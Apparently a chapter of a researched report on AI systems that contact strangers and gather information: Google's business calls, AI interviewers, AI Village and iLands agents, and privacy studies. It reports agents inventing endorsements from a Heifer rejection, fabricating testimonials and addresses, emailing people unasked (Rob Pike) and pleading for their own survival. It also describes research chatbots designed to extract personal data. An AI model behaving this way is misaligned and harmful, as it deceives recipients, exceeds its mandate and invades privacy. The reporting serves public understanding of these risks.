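| Recipient | Local businesses that fit the request | The phone number on a business's Google profile |
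| Channel | Phone | Phone, text or WhatsApp |
| Questions | Prices, stock, waiting times, free appointments | Opening hours, stock of items in demand |
| How to stop it | Say so on the call, or change the profile settings | The same, or reply STOP to a message |
| Where the answer goes | To the customer | To the business's public profile |

In July 2025, Google Search in the US added a feature that uses AI to call local businesses and ask about prices. Robby Stein, a vice president at Google, gave pet grooming and dry cleaning as examples, according to PYMNTS's *Google Adds AI-Powered Local Business Calling to Search*. Subscribers to Google's paid AI plans can make more requests than other users. The service is still unavailable in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska.

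The customer describes the job and when it needs doing. Search Engine Journal reports that the customer must then confirm that Google may call businesses and share those details. The details can include the customer's name, so Google also gives businesses information about the person who requested the calls. Google says the quotes usually arrive by email in about 30 minutes. The price check doesn't include booking, so the customer has to contact the chosen business, although Google offers a separate service that calls to make appointments.

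Calls to check whether shops have a product work in much the same way. Users search for a product, such as a toy, with the words "near me" and answer a few questions about what they want. Google then calls relevant shops and sends a summary by text or email (Google, 2025).

One request can lead Google to call several businesses, so popular questions could become a nuisance to them. Suppose ten people want to know what the same five salons charge for a haircut. Google would make 50 calls if it handled each request separately, but only five if it shared each salon's answer with all ten people. Google's limit on repeat calls for the same information should matter more as the service grows, but its help page doesn't give the number.

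Google's *Help protect against fraudulent calls and texts* includes sample scripts that show how the caller introduces itself. The caller gives Google's name and the reason for the call, then explains that the service is automated and that Google records the call to improve its services. The script does not use the word "AI", and "automated service" could also describe a much older kind of phone system. The introduction is still clearer than Rachel's, which left nearly everyone who answered thinking they were speaking to a person.

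The scripts also help businesses spot impostors. People who sell marketing schemes sometimes call businesses and claim to work "with Google", and real automated calls from Google make that claim easier to believe. Google says its automated calls come from a set list of numbers and never ask for payment or personal information. On WhatsApp, Google's account has a blue verification mark.

When a business's answer to a listing check leads to a change in its Google profile, Google marks the change as "Pending" and reviews it, which can take five business days. Google may also write a post on the business's behalf from what someone said on a call or in a message. It then emails the business, which can remove the post. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Call, Text or WhatsApp To Confirm Business Details* reproduces an email in which Google tells businesses that it may also add photos they send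 to their profiles. In the email, Google also reminds them to follow its content policies when they answer, to help prevent account suspensions.

Whoever answers the phone can therefore end up speaking publicly for the business. If the bartender at Doogies had told Google that a pint cost "Twenty-five pound", the review might have caught the joke, and the owner could have corrected the price afterwards. According to PinMeTo, a company that manages business listings, owners have had a "Collected Info" page since June 2026. It shows each detail Google has gathered, where it came from and when, and lets the owner remove it. Few people who answer an AI system's questions have a comparable way to see and remove what it collected.

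A business can stop the calls fairly easily. An employee can say "Please stop calling my business" during one, and the profile has separate switches for customers' enquiries and for listing checks. But Google warns that human staff may still ring occasionally after a business opts out. Google also makes some calls only to map a company's phone menu (press one for sales, two for repairs), and to stop those, a business has to ring a different number and leave a voicemail.

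Businesses may soon use their own AI agents to answer some of these questions. OpenAI's help pages for *ChatGPT* already offer businesses a way to keep their details up to date and set up an agent that answers customers' questions. If a salon's agent can provide the price of a haircut, staff don't have to interrupt their work to answer.

### AI interviewers

Shop staff can answer most of Google's questions in a sentence, but other AI systems conduct whole interviews, including job interviews. Job interviews are a borderline case of AI-initiated contact because the applicant has already approached the employer. They still show whether people will stay on the line with an AI interviewer.

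*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a field experiment that randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. About 5% of the applicants who got the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected another 7% of interviews. Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI.

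The AI interviews also led to better results for the employer. Compared with applicants who spoke to a human, 12% more received an offer, 18% more started work and 17% more were still in the job after 30 days.

These applicants had a strong reason to finish, since hanging up could lose them a job. The people Rachel called got nothing in return for answering, and only about half of those who picked up gave a price. An AI survey that calls strangers will probably get a result closer to Rachel's, however good its voice is.

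### AI companies that question their users

AI companies also ask their own users for information, usually in very small amounts. A chatbot may show a thumbs up and a thumbs down under an answer, or show two answers side by side and ask which is better. The developer can then train a model to produce more of what people preferred. These prompts appear in conversations that users started, so they fall just outside the definition of AI-initiated contact. They take a second or two to answer and reveal little, since a thumbs down could mean that the answer was wrong, rude or too long.

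Anthropic built Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts research interviews and passes the results to human researchers. The company first tested it on 1,250 professionals, including 1,000 from the general workforce and 125 scientists. In December 2025, it offered interviews to Claude's users. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries answered in seven days, in 70 languages.

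The interviewer asked what people wanted from AI, whether they had got it and what scared them. One question began "If you could wave a magic wand". Claude then sorted the open-ended answers into categories, and only 1% of respondents described no wish. Matching the pace of about 11,500 interviews a day would take more than 1,900 human interviewers doing six each.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes itself as probably the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever. The Next Web finds that plausible and compares the study with the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of between 52,000 and 59,000 testimonies about genocide. Anthropic's study includes more people, but a chat about AI is much less substantial than a survivor's testimony. All of Anthropic's respondents already used Claude, so the study can't show what people who avoid AI want from it. The count of 80,508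 respondents also isn't enough to calculate a completion rate, which would require the number of people who saw the invitation or gave up halfway.

For interview sessions since 23 March 2026, Anthropic collects the responses together with account data and details such as the time of the session. It may use them for "research and improvements", publish them with identifying details removed, and share them with selected outsiders such as researchers or journalists. Anthropic says it follows the participant's choices about publication and sharing where a session offers them. It may also combine the responses with aggregated summaries of how the person uses Claude, and compare a person's answers across studies. The December interviews fall under separate, earlier terms. Anthropic runs the interviewer only on its Free, Pro and Max plans, so people don't get these interviews when they use Claude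 through an employer's business account.

Removing someone's name does not always make them anonymous. Anthropic's page about the study quotes a freelancer in the United States who got the right diagnosis with Claude's help after being "misdiagnosed for over 9 years". A stranger could not identify the freelancer from this quotation, but a friend or former doctor might. The risk grows as answers become more detailed, and getting detailed answers is the reason to use an interviewer instead of a thumbs-up button.

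### What users learn and recipients don't

All these products give the person who signs up more control than the person who gets the call. A dot's user chooses its goal and apps before it does anything, and a customer has to agree before Google calls a salon. The salon can change its settings in advance if someone there knows about them, but otherwise it can't refuse until Google calls.

The models in these products also have less freedom to choose whom they contact than Organ's agent had when it picked Jay. Google's callers contact businesses that fit a search or appear in Google's listings, and Meta's bots wrote only to people who had recently written to them. A dot looking for business leads could come closest to Organ's agent, depending on what its user lets it do.

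Companies say the most about what triggers their products and how to turn them off, which customers need to know to use them. They tend to leave out facts that matter mainly to people who aren't customers. In its story about the invoice, for instance, OpenAI does not say whether the publication knew that an agent had prepared it.

Companies most often leave out what happens to the answers they collect, and even Google, which documents its calls better than most, does not fully explain this. Google tells customers that the reviewers who help improve its Search models see data disconnected from users' accounts, and that automated tools remove much of the identifying information. The employee who answers the phone hears that the recording will "help improve Google services", which could mean anything from checking call quality to training a speech model. Google does not state on its help pages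 about the calls how long it keeps the recording.

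## What happened when agents chose strangers to write to?

Organ's agent wrote to one stranger about a discount, but other agents with an email account and a much broader goal have written to dozens or even hundreds of people. The best records of this come from AI Village, which the US non-profit Sage started in April 2025 with four agents that each had a computer and shared a group chat. Sage gives the agents a new goal every one to three weeks and publishes transcripts of their work, so outsiders can trace an email back to the steps that produced it.

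### A survey without its experiment

In September 2025 the Village agents' goal was to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. Tekofsky writes in *Research Robots* that the six agents then in the Village chose to study how much people trust recommendations from an AI. Claude Opus 4.1 planned for 90 variations and 126 participants. Claude Sonnet 3.7 drafted a sign-up form for sessions in rooms that did not exist.

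The plan also promised participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which the agents could provide. Sage's staff sent three messages to stop the agents misleading people. GPT-5 wrote a separate survey that promised payment and cited an ethics board, but never showed it to anyone. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, the agents removed the promise of confidentiality and warned participants that their answers would be public. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this day-by-day summary, which may contain errors.

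The agents then had trouble finding people to ask. Discord's tests for telling humans from bots kept them out, Reddit blocked them, and Twitter had suspended some of their accounts, but email still worked. According to the summary, Opus 4.1 sent personal messages to more than 25 professors at MIT, Stanford and four other universities, which brought in almost nobody. Tekofsky writes that Sonnet 3.7 ran the main recruitment drive, a large email campaign followed by a Twitter post, but had made up most of the email addresses. Staff had reminded the agents that they could use email and Twitter, but the agents picked the recipients and wrote the messages.

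Thirty-nine people answered the survey. The agents asked for the last digit of each person's birth year, which they had planned to use to sort people into groups that would see different versions. They never built the sorting step, so there were no groups to compare. No set of answers could have settled the question the agents had set out to study, so the survey's value of information for that question was zero before they sent the first email.

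### A rejection becomes an endorsement

Later that autumn, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. According to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the models had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. Most of the 300 contained false statements.

The agents emailed charities while pursuing the goal "reduce global poverty as much as you can". Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks which benefits someone qualifies for, and the agents tried to get charities to use it. Only Heifer International answered, turning down Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 in separate replies. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that at least one of the replies was probably automatic.

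Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and told the other agents that this counted as "social proof". Their later emails contained claims such as these:

| Agent | What it told other charities about Heifer |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | A senior director had tested the tool |
| Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted it |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Heifer had pointed out its potential for addiction recovery programmes |
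| Opus 4.1 | Heifer had "validated" it and was "deploying globally" |

Kozobarich reports that by the end of the campaign, recipients were reading that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90%.

The way these agents remember partly explains this. An agent starts each session with a prompt that includes its memory file. After 40 actions it decides what to add to the file, and when the file gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. This process tends to keep conclusions better than the doubts attached to them. The agents also read each other's messages, so one agent's misreading can enter several memories, and the agent that made the mistake may then take the others' agreement as confirmation.

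Lost doubts can't be the whole explanation, though. Tekofsky found both the rejection and the claim of social proof in Opus 4.1's memory, and the agent used the flattering claim. The emails promoting a daily puzzle to games journalists weren't based on a misleading reply. They were mostly accurate at first, but after five or ten messages they included invented teacher testimonials and player numbers. The only reasoning Sonnet 3.7 recorded for one set of figures was that "traction metrics" would "demonstrate relevance". Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie. A simpler reading is that the models wrote what persuasive emails usually contain, whether or not they had facts to support it.

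Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each sent seven emails. Gemini's were all truthful, while GPT-5 made up endorsements in its emails. This is too small a sample to rank the two models, but Gemini's emails show that the task could be done honestly.

### Thank-you notes on Christmas Day

Sage let the agents keep emailing strangers, and in December 2025 it gave them the goal "Do random acts of kindness". Claude Opus 4.5 spent Christmas Day thanking well-known programmers. Willison (2025) reconstructed the sequence from the published transcripts in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The agent wrote to Anders Hejlsberg at 10:14, to Guido van Rossum at 10:28 and to Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go, at 10:43.

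Pike had not given the agent his email address. The agent took it from the website GitHub, where the plain-text version of the record of a change to Go's code shows the author's address. Programmers attach an address to their code so that people can ask about the code, but the agent used Pike's to send a six-paragraph tribute, which is another example of the problem that contextual integrity describes.

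Pike posted the email with a string of obscenities and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." The email did not ask for information or anything else, but it included a notice that the Village publishes all conversations with its agents by default, so a reply from Pike would have become public too.

According to the transcript, the agent checked that its sent mail folder had grown from 58 messages to 59, then declared the third act of kindness complete and began looking for a fourth recipient, with Linus Torvalds and Ken Thompson among the candidates. The check confirmed that the email had gone out, but not that the recipient was pleased to get it. Kozobarich finds the same weakness across the Village's projects. When a goal has no visible end, the agents make up their own signs of completion, and often choose bad ones. Another of the Village's agents, Opus 4.6, described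 stopping as the hardest skill for an agent.

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, replied to Willison that Sage had now added an instruction to the agents' prompt against sending unsolicited email, and had also messaged them about it. He conceded that "we probably should have made this prompt change sooner", when the agents began writing to charities. He still expected that the emails had wasted very little time, and he may be right, since even 500 emails at a minute each would take only about eight hours to read. Pike's complaint, though, was about being thanked by a machine whose makers, in his view, were wrecking the planet.

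The message to Pike named its sender as "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw several people take this to mean that Anthropic had emailed him. Pike might have blamed Anthropic, which developed the model but had no part in the decision to email him. Sage operated the agent and had set its goal.

Willison argues that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time, and at first thought that Sage should switch off the agents' email. He then realized that this would not be enough, because the agents had an unrestricted computer and could have opened a free email account elsewhere. Sage also had to tell them not to write. The rule still applied during a later fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders and, according to Kozobarich, had made it harder to reach donors. The agents put more work into proving that their donation links were genuine than into finding people to click on them.

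### iLands

Sage could give all its agents new instructions by changing one prompt. On iLands, members of the public create the agents, and the company provides email addresses and tools for working online. The iLands agents pay for their computing from a limited budget of tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to calculate charges for running a model, and they can earn more by selling services. Wren's $30 offer to the science writer John Horgan was one of many such pitches.

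The targeting was often good. DB Pro published a $20 offer from Razzlo, another iLands agent, and remarked, "I cannot fault the targeting". An agent called Leo Ashford told the journalist Ernie Smith that his newsletter's error page repeated a myth about the origin of the number 404, then offered to do that kind of research for a fee. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Smith calls this insulting because he is a freelancer who does that kind of research himself. Other messages were harder to understand. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists an agent that wanted to watch street cameras and describe what happened, and one that complained about a cold email it had received from a stranger "demanding unpaid content". *An "AI Agent" is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) describes a request for space on a games site to advertise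 a five-page adventure.

Several agents appealed to sympathy. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an agent called Yun that reported no orders in 26 days and called looking for work "a survival mechanic for me". Its profile picture seems to show a child of about twelve. Yun also said it had not contacted one outlet because of the outlet's published policy against AI-written submissions. If that is true, a public notice can keep some agents away. The Guinndex has its own notice, presumably for the same purpose.

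Jeff Sebo, who studies the ethics of AI at New York University, got more of these emails than anyone else who has published a count. Nearly all began with his research on whether AI systems could be conscious. In most, the agents asked for money or work, but in some they asked only for information, such as what it would mean for an AI to have a body.

| Inbox | Emails from iLands agents | Period | Average |
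|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Sebo | About 40 | One week | Nearly six a day |
| Ernie Smith of Tedium | More than 12 | Three days | At least four a day |
| Futurism, where Tangermann works | More than 12 | Six weeks | At least two a week |

iLands' founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo on X. He said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails", but that the burden on recipients was "just as real". iLands had added an unsubscribe option, and Tang said it was still reviewing limits on how often agents write, controls for stopping contact, and "cross-agent deduplication", which would presumably mean checking whether another agent had already written to the same person. Koebler confirmed that the emails now carried a link for refusing either one sender's messages or everything from iLands.

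Tang's account may well be accurate, but iLands still bears much of the responsibility. An agent can end up emailing Jeff Sebo without being ordered to if it has an email account, its budget shrinks with every action, and it can earn more only by finding customers. The unsubscribe link can spare Sebo a second email, but the next philosopher will also have to receive one before being able to unsubscribe.

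Some iLands agents have since tried a less intrusive approach. In October 2026, favour_ilands, a self-described iLands agent, published *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*. The post confirms that the emails were real and also quotes Tang: "Agent autonomy is no excuse for burdening someone else's inbox." It ends by inviting readers to send in a claim for checking. The post is still an advertisement that asks people for information, but it only takes up the time of those who choose to read it.

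### Emails that nobody admits to sending

Other researchers have heard from agents that said they were acting for themselves. Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario* gives three examples, one from a New York Times report. "Isabella Cognita", an agent running on Claude Opus 5, wrote to Cameron Berg about his paper on language models that report subjective experience and offered its own view of "a class of question I have first-person access to". Another agent asked the Oxford researcher Toby Ord to help pay for its continued existence. A third told Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, that his work "addresses questions I actually face".

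Tom's Guide treats all three as the agents' own idea, but the text alone can't establish that, and the same is true of the emails to Bruce Schneier. Kgomo asks what could separate evidence about a system's condition from evidence about its operator, instructions or platform, and points out that a claim of distress in an email can't separate them. AI Village's emails are better evidence because the transcripts show each step between the goal and the message.

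Tailored emails from people add to the confusion. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, noticed a sharp rise in messages that seemed to come from someone asking an AI to find 500 writers and send each a personal note about a new project. Those would count as requested contact, but the recipient sees much the same stranger with a surprisingly detailed interest in their work, whether or not a person requested the message.

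Schneier's first correspondent, which called itself Tenner, offered an explanation of why agents email people. Tenner wrote that it declared itself an AI in everything it posted, but websites' bot defences blocked it just as they would block a program that hid what it was, which it thought rewarded concealment. Mail providers accepted six of its seven emails. Nobody has confirmed Tenner's account, but the AI Village agents had the same experience when they looked for survey participants. Email is one of the few remaining ways to contact a stranger without first proving that you are human, so sites that block agents may be leading more of them to use it.

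### The same few inboxes

The agents in these cases wrote to famous programmers, technology journalists and philosophers who write about machine minds, rather than to a random sample of people. Sonnet 3.7 drafted a survey invitation to Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

Schneier suspects that models learn from their training text to write to him about odd security problems, since people have been doing so for years. One of his readers jokingly suggested spreading the message online that "Bruce doesn't respond to AI agent emails" before the next round of training. The underlying theory is reasonable, because models that learned from much the same text and search the same web with similar goals will tend to arrive at the same names. Agents on small budgets that look for someone who might care whether AI systems survive will each find Sebo quickly.

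Publicity exaggerates the pattern because journalists and professors are also the people most likely to post about a strange email and have others notice. A plumber would probably delete it. But publicity can't explain why one professor received 40 emails in a week from a single platform.

Each of those emails might have been defensible on its own. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* had 77,508 active agents as of 23 October 2026. Suppose one in a hundred of them each sent a single email to someone on a list of 100 well-known researchers. That would make 775 emails, or about eight per researcher. If the agents all preferred the same ten names, those ten people would get about 78 each. A limit of one email per agent would not reduce these numbers, because each agent sends only one.

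A more considerate agent would not solve this either. In the earlier example of the hall with no listed price, a sender that valued a recipient's time at $1 per email stopped after four emails. An iLands agent could make the same calculation before writing to Sebo and still get it wrong, because it would not know that 39 others had written that week and that he had much less patience for one more. Only someone who can see all the agents' mail can work out the real burden on a recipient, and on iLands that is the company.

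The usual definition of spam has a similar gap. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks junk mail, defines it as email that is unsolicited and sent in bulk, but Kgomo notes that a recipient can't tell from one tailored message how large the campaign behind it is. Forty agents that each write one careful letter have not obviously sent anything in bulk, though Sebo still received such letters in bulk.

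### How many emails, and how welcome

Nobody has published a total for these messages. Kgomo argues that a claim about scale would need delivery records and a fixed observation period, and the published figures seldom have both. The version of Tekofsky's post about the charities that Willison quoted stated that the agents "sent" about 300 emails. The post now states that they "attempted to send" them, which is a large difference because most of the addresses did not exist. *Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment* reports that AI Village's own site put the number of thank-you notes in the "hundreds". The iLands agent that checked Smith's story found that his subtitle mentioned half a dozen emails in two days and his article more than a dozen in three. iLands' home page shows live figures for agents, posts and activity on X, where 5,210 of its agents have acted at least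 once, but none for emails.

It is even harder to tell how many recipients were glad to hear from an agent. Thousands of people read Pike's angry reaction, but a programmer who enjoyed a thank-you note had no reason to tell anyone. The professors' silence after the Village invited them to take its survey could mean that they were annoyed or uninterested, or that the addresses never existed. Binksmith, who was best placed to see the replies, said that people had reacted more negatively than Sage would have predicted.

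At least one recipient gave an agent paid work. According to iLands, its agent Pip, which describes itself as a writer, emailed Shevlin to look for work and received a reply and a paid commission. Shevlin had earlier told Fast Company that he expected AI systems to start more of these exchanges. iLands now presents Pip's "one careful email" as a success story on its home page, where any agent looking for likely customers can read it.

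## How much do people reveal when an AI system asks?

Few of the strangers in these cases replied, so experiments offer more evidence than the cases do of how much people tell an AI system once they are talking to it. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues built chatbots to collect personal facts and tested them on 502 people.

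### A trial of twelve chatbots

The researchers combined four questioning strategies with three language models to make twelve chatbots and randomly assigned each participant to one. The benign chatbots only chatted. The direct ones openly asked for personal facts in every turn of the conversation. The user-benefit ones helped with whatever the person had raised, then asked for personal facts. The reciprocal ones did the same but also expressed sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. Participants chose their own topics.

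A separate language model, trained to extract facts from text, then searched the conversations for 103 kinds of personal information, from names to credit card numbers. Disclosure was measured as the number of facts it found. One researcher coded 60 of the conversations by hand, and the results closely matched the model's (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). One weakness of the measure is that it counts a hobby the same as a health condition.

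| Strategy | Personal facts collected | Conversations where people showed discomfort | People confirmed to have given false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Close to none | Not reported | 3 |
| Direct | Most | 33.6% | 16 |
| User-benefit | About the same as direct | 19% | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than direct, far more than benign | None | 4 |

Every difference in the number of facts was highly significant (p < 0.001) except the one between direct and user-benefit. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They mentioned health and income less often. To find false answers, Zhan and colleagues compared what a sample of participants told the chatbot with what they had already told Prolific, the website that recruited them.

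Model size also mattered. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) collected more personal information than the 8-billion version (p = 0.04) and a 7-billion model from Mistral (p = 0.0005). The two small models did not differ detectably. Mistral's model usually asked for personal facts in the first two or three exchanges and then drifted into just answering questions. The largest model kept asking, often several questions at once. Participants noticed that it asked for a lot of information, but they did not rate it as riskier or less trustworthy than the others. All three models are far weaker than those on sale in late 2026. A current model would probably hold a better conversation but might also be more likely to refuse the task.

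### Why sympathy works

Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the clear winner, which is true only if the quality of the answers matters more than the quantity. Elsewhere they describe its results more exactly as "less but more truthful data". An operator would do better with blunt questions if it wants a long list of facts, and with sympathy if it has to rely on them.

Chatbots using the three probing strategies asked for personal facts at similar rates, so the number of requests doesn't explain why people reacted differently. Relevance seems to explain part of the difference. One participant told a user-benefit chatbot about feeling awkward with colleagues and wanting to change jobs, and expected a question about skills, but the chatbot asked for a name and an age. The reciprocal chatbots asked questions closely related to the person's worries, and participants rated those questions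 about as relevant and justified as the benign chatbot's. A person who talked to a direct chatbot wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated", while one who talked to a reciprocal chatbot recalled that the questioning "wasn't too sensitive and was done in a polite and kind manner".

The strategy is named after people's habit of answering one confidence with another. It is less clear that this works with a machine. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, people felt closer to partners whose replies revealed more about themselves, and AI-written replies revealed more than human ones. However, the AI outperformed humans only when it was labelled as human. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes the evidence on machine self-disclosure as mixed. A few of Zhan and colleagues' participants found the chatbot's stories "inauthentic",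 but none complained about its supportive tone, so the sympathy probably had more effect than the stories.

Almost everyone interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and some had talked about grief and trauma. Most did nothing to protect their privacy in such conversations.

The low risk ratings describe how risky the reciprocal chatbots felt to use. The same researchers received the answers from every chatbot, so a sympathetic tone did not make the answers any safer to give. It did make people less likely to protect themselves by lying, as many of the others had done.

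### Paid volunteers and strangers

Everyone in the trial had agreed to chat and was paid $4 for about 20 minutes. All had used chatbots before and had completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific. They knew the study was about what it is like to talk to a chatbot, but learned its full purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data. Zhan and colleagues also excluded 30 people who had barely interacted with their chatbot. That is sensible in a trial, but the large majority of people who get an unexpected email would barely interact.

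So the trial mostly measures what happens after someone has decided to talk, and an operator that contacts strangers must first get them to talk. Most plain questions in the Instagram experiments got no informative reply. But emails cost little to send. If an agent wrote to 1,000 strangers, drew 50 into conversation and did as well as the trial's best chatbots, it would still learn something personal about more than 45 people.

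Those best chatbots also got people to reveal much more than a form did. Zhan and colleagues offered 50 other people an optional form before a chat, supposedly to personalise the chat. Only 12 (24%) entered anything. With the largest model, 39 of 40 people gave personal facts to the user-benefit chatbot and 40 of 43 to the reciprocal one. People answered the form's open question with statements such as "I like country music", while one person told a reciprocal chatbot about meeting a partner at 16 and marrying against a parent's wishes.

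A second comparison in the paper is weaker than it looks. 6% of people completed the whole form, whereas people answered 84% to 88% of the two chatbots' personal questions. But the form had 15 fields, and someone with an 84% chance of answering each question would answer all 15 only about 7% of the time. The form also had a button for skipping it, which a chatbot's question doesn't have.

### Do people tell a machine more than they tell a person?

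People report fewer depressive symptoms when an interviewer takes part than when they answer alone online, according to research cited in *Mode Effects Between Telephone and Web Interviews in the Post-COVID-19 Questionnaire Survey*. They might also reveal more to a chatbot than to an interviewer, because no person is there to be shocked by their answers.

Some participants in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of a health-coaching system with a diary, reported telling it things they would not normally tell other people, including about the death of a relative. Most respondents in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) said they were at least as comfortable discussing money, crime and violence with an AI interviewer as with a human one. But in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), 44 of 64 people expected no great difference in what they would disclose,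 while 14 found a chatbot easier to tell things to and 6 preferred a human.

One experiment found instead that people were less willing to disclose health information to a chatbot than to a doctor in person. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The script was the same for everyone. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor over a computer and 3.85 with a chatbot. The gap between the chatbot and the doctor in person was significant, but the gap between the chatbot and the doctor over a computer was not. Many people in the computer group also seem to have doubted that the doctor was human, since their agreement that they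 had chatted with a machine averaged 5.1 out of 7, compared with 5.9 in the chatbot group. The result may therefore have more to do with communicating through a screen than with AI. The study also didn't measure actual disclosure.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) compared the answers students gave in text interviews with a person or a small AI model. They randomly assigned 41 students to one or the other and told them which. The topic, asking for help with university work, was not very sensitive.

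| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters in total | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| People who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | None of 21 |

The AI got 65% more text from people by asking more than twice as many questions. It took about three seconds to produce each question, while the human interviewers took 39. The differences in specificity and in the length of each answer could easily be due to chance. The students may have skipped questions because refusing a machine feels less rude, which would be a useful protection, or because the AI kept probing and became repetitive.

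Larger studies also suggest that AI interviewers get more information mainly because they keep asking and people mostly keep answering. The Democracy Institute's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment with 2,243 US adults in which a chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions got more information about people's views on immigration and tariffs than a standard survey did. In the job interviews in the Philippines, Jabarian and Henkel found that the AI's interviews were more consistent than the recruiters' and contained more information relevant to hiring. Neither result requires people to trust a machine more than a person.

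An AI interviewer may also miss signs that it should stop. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) found that in the interviews people were least comfortable with, they seldom told the AI about their discomfort and tended to complain in the survey afterwards.

### Facts that nobody stated

Counting only the facts people state misses what a reader can infer from them. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) were the first to show in detail how well language models make such inferences. In their best-known example, someone complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns.

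Staab and colleagues gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight traits of each user, including age, income and place of birth. The researchers also read the profiles carefully and recorded their own answers. GPT-4's first guess matched theirs 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time, though the researchers could have been wrong about the person. The models were about 240 times faster than the human readers, at a hundredth of the cost. After software removed every place name it could find, GPT-4 still matched the researchers' answer for location about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

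In one simulation, a chatbot posed as friendly company while trying to learn its user's location, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, and the users had instructions not to reveal these details. The chatbot was right 59.2% of the time overall. Its accuracy was 60.3% for location, which is impressive, and 67.9% for sex, which is much less so because guessing would be right about half the time.

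Later work finds the same problem in longer conversations. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) generated 240 chats between a chatbot and simulated people, whose profiles came from a US health survey. A model that read one chat could recover between 33% and 41% of a profile, or roughly seven to nine of its 21 traits. When it guessed a trait, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. Short chats were not noticeably safer than long ones. Claude could see the profiles when it wrote the simulated people's messages, so it may have dropped more hints than a real person would, although the chats disclosed about as much as real counselling transcripts.

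People can still reveal private information when their own AI assistant answers for them. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, had assistants reply to routine requests on behalf of invented users, each with a sensitive trait. An assistant booking a hotel for someone with diabetes might ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, and the travel coordinator could then guess the condition. Asking only whether the room has a fridge would meet the same need without mentioning medicine. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash almost never named the sensitive trait, but a second model that read their replies could still infer it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases respectively. The second model had three guesses at each of five replies and needed only one to be right, so a single reply would reveal less.

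### From a few traits to one person

People tend to be more guarded about their names than about other facts that could identify them. In a survey reported in *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, respondents were more comfortable giving a chatbot health and demographic information than details that identified them directly. But ordinary traits can also identify a person when enough of them are combined.

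Suppose an AI system talks to someone in a city of 1,000,000 people and learns four things, none of which is a secret.

| What the system learns | Share of people it fits | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| Age in years | 1 in 80 | 6,250 |
| District | 1 in 20 | About 313 |
| Occupation | 1 in 200 | About 1.6 |

If the traits are independent of each other, each combination fits about 1.6 people on average. The number varies between combinations, and if it varies only by chance, about one person in five is the only one with their combination. Knowing one more fact about a person that is true of about 1 in 10 people, such as being left-handed, would raise the chance that they are the only match to about 86%.

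Real traits are not independent, so how much a detail helps to identify someone depends on what is already known about them. Learning that a midwife is a woman narrows the search very little, but if the midwife is a man, that detail may be enough to identify him. Guven and colleagues kept their students' individual details private because the combination of age, gender, region of origin, course and type of degree came close to singling out each of the 41.

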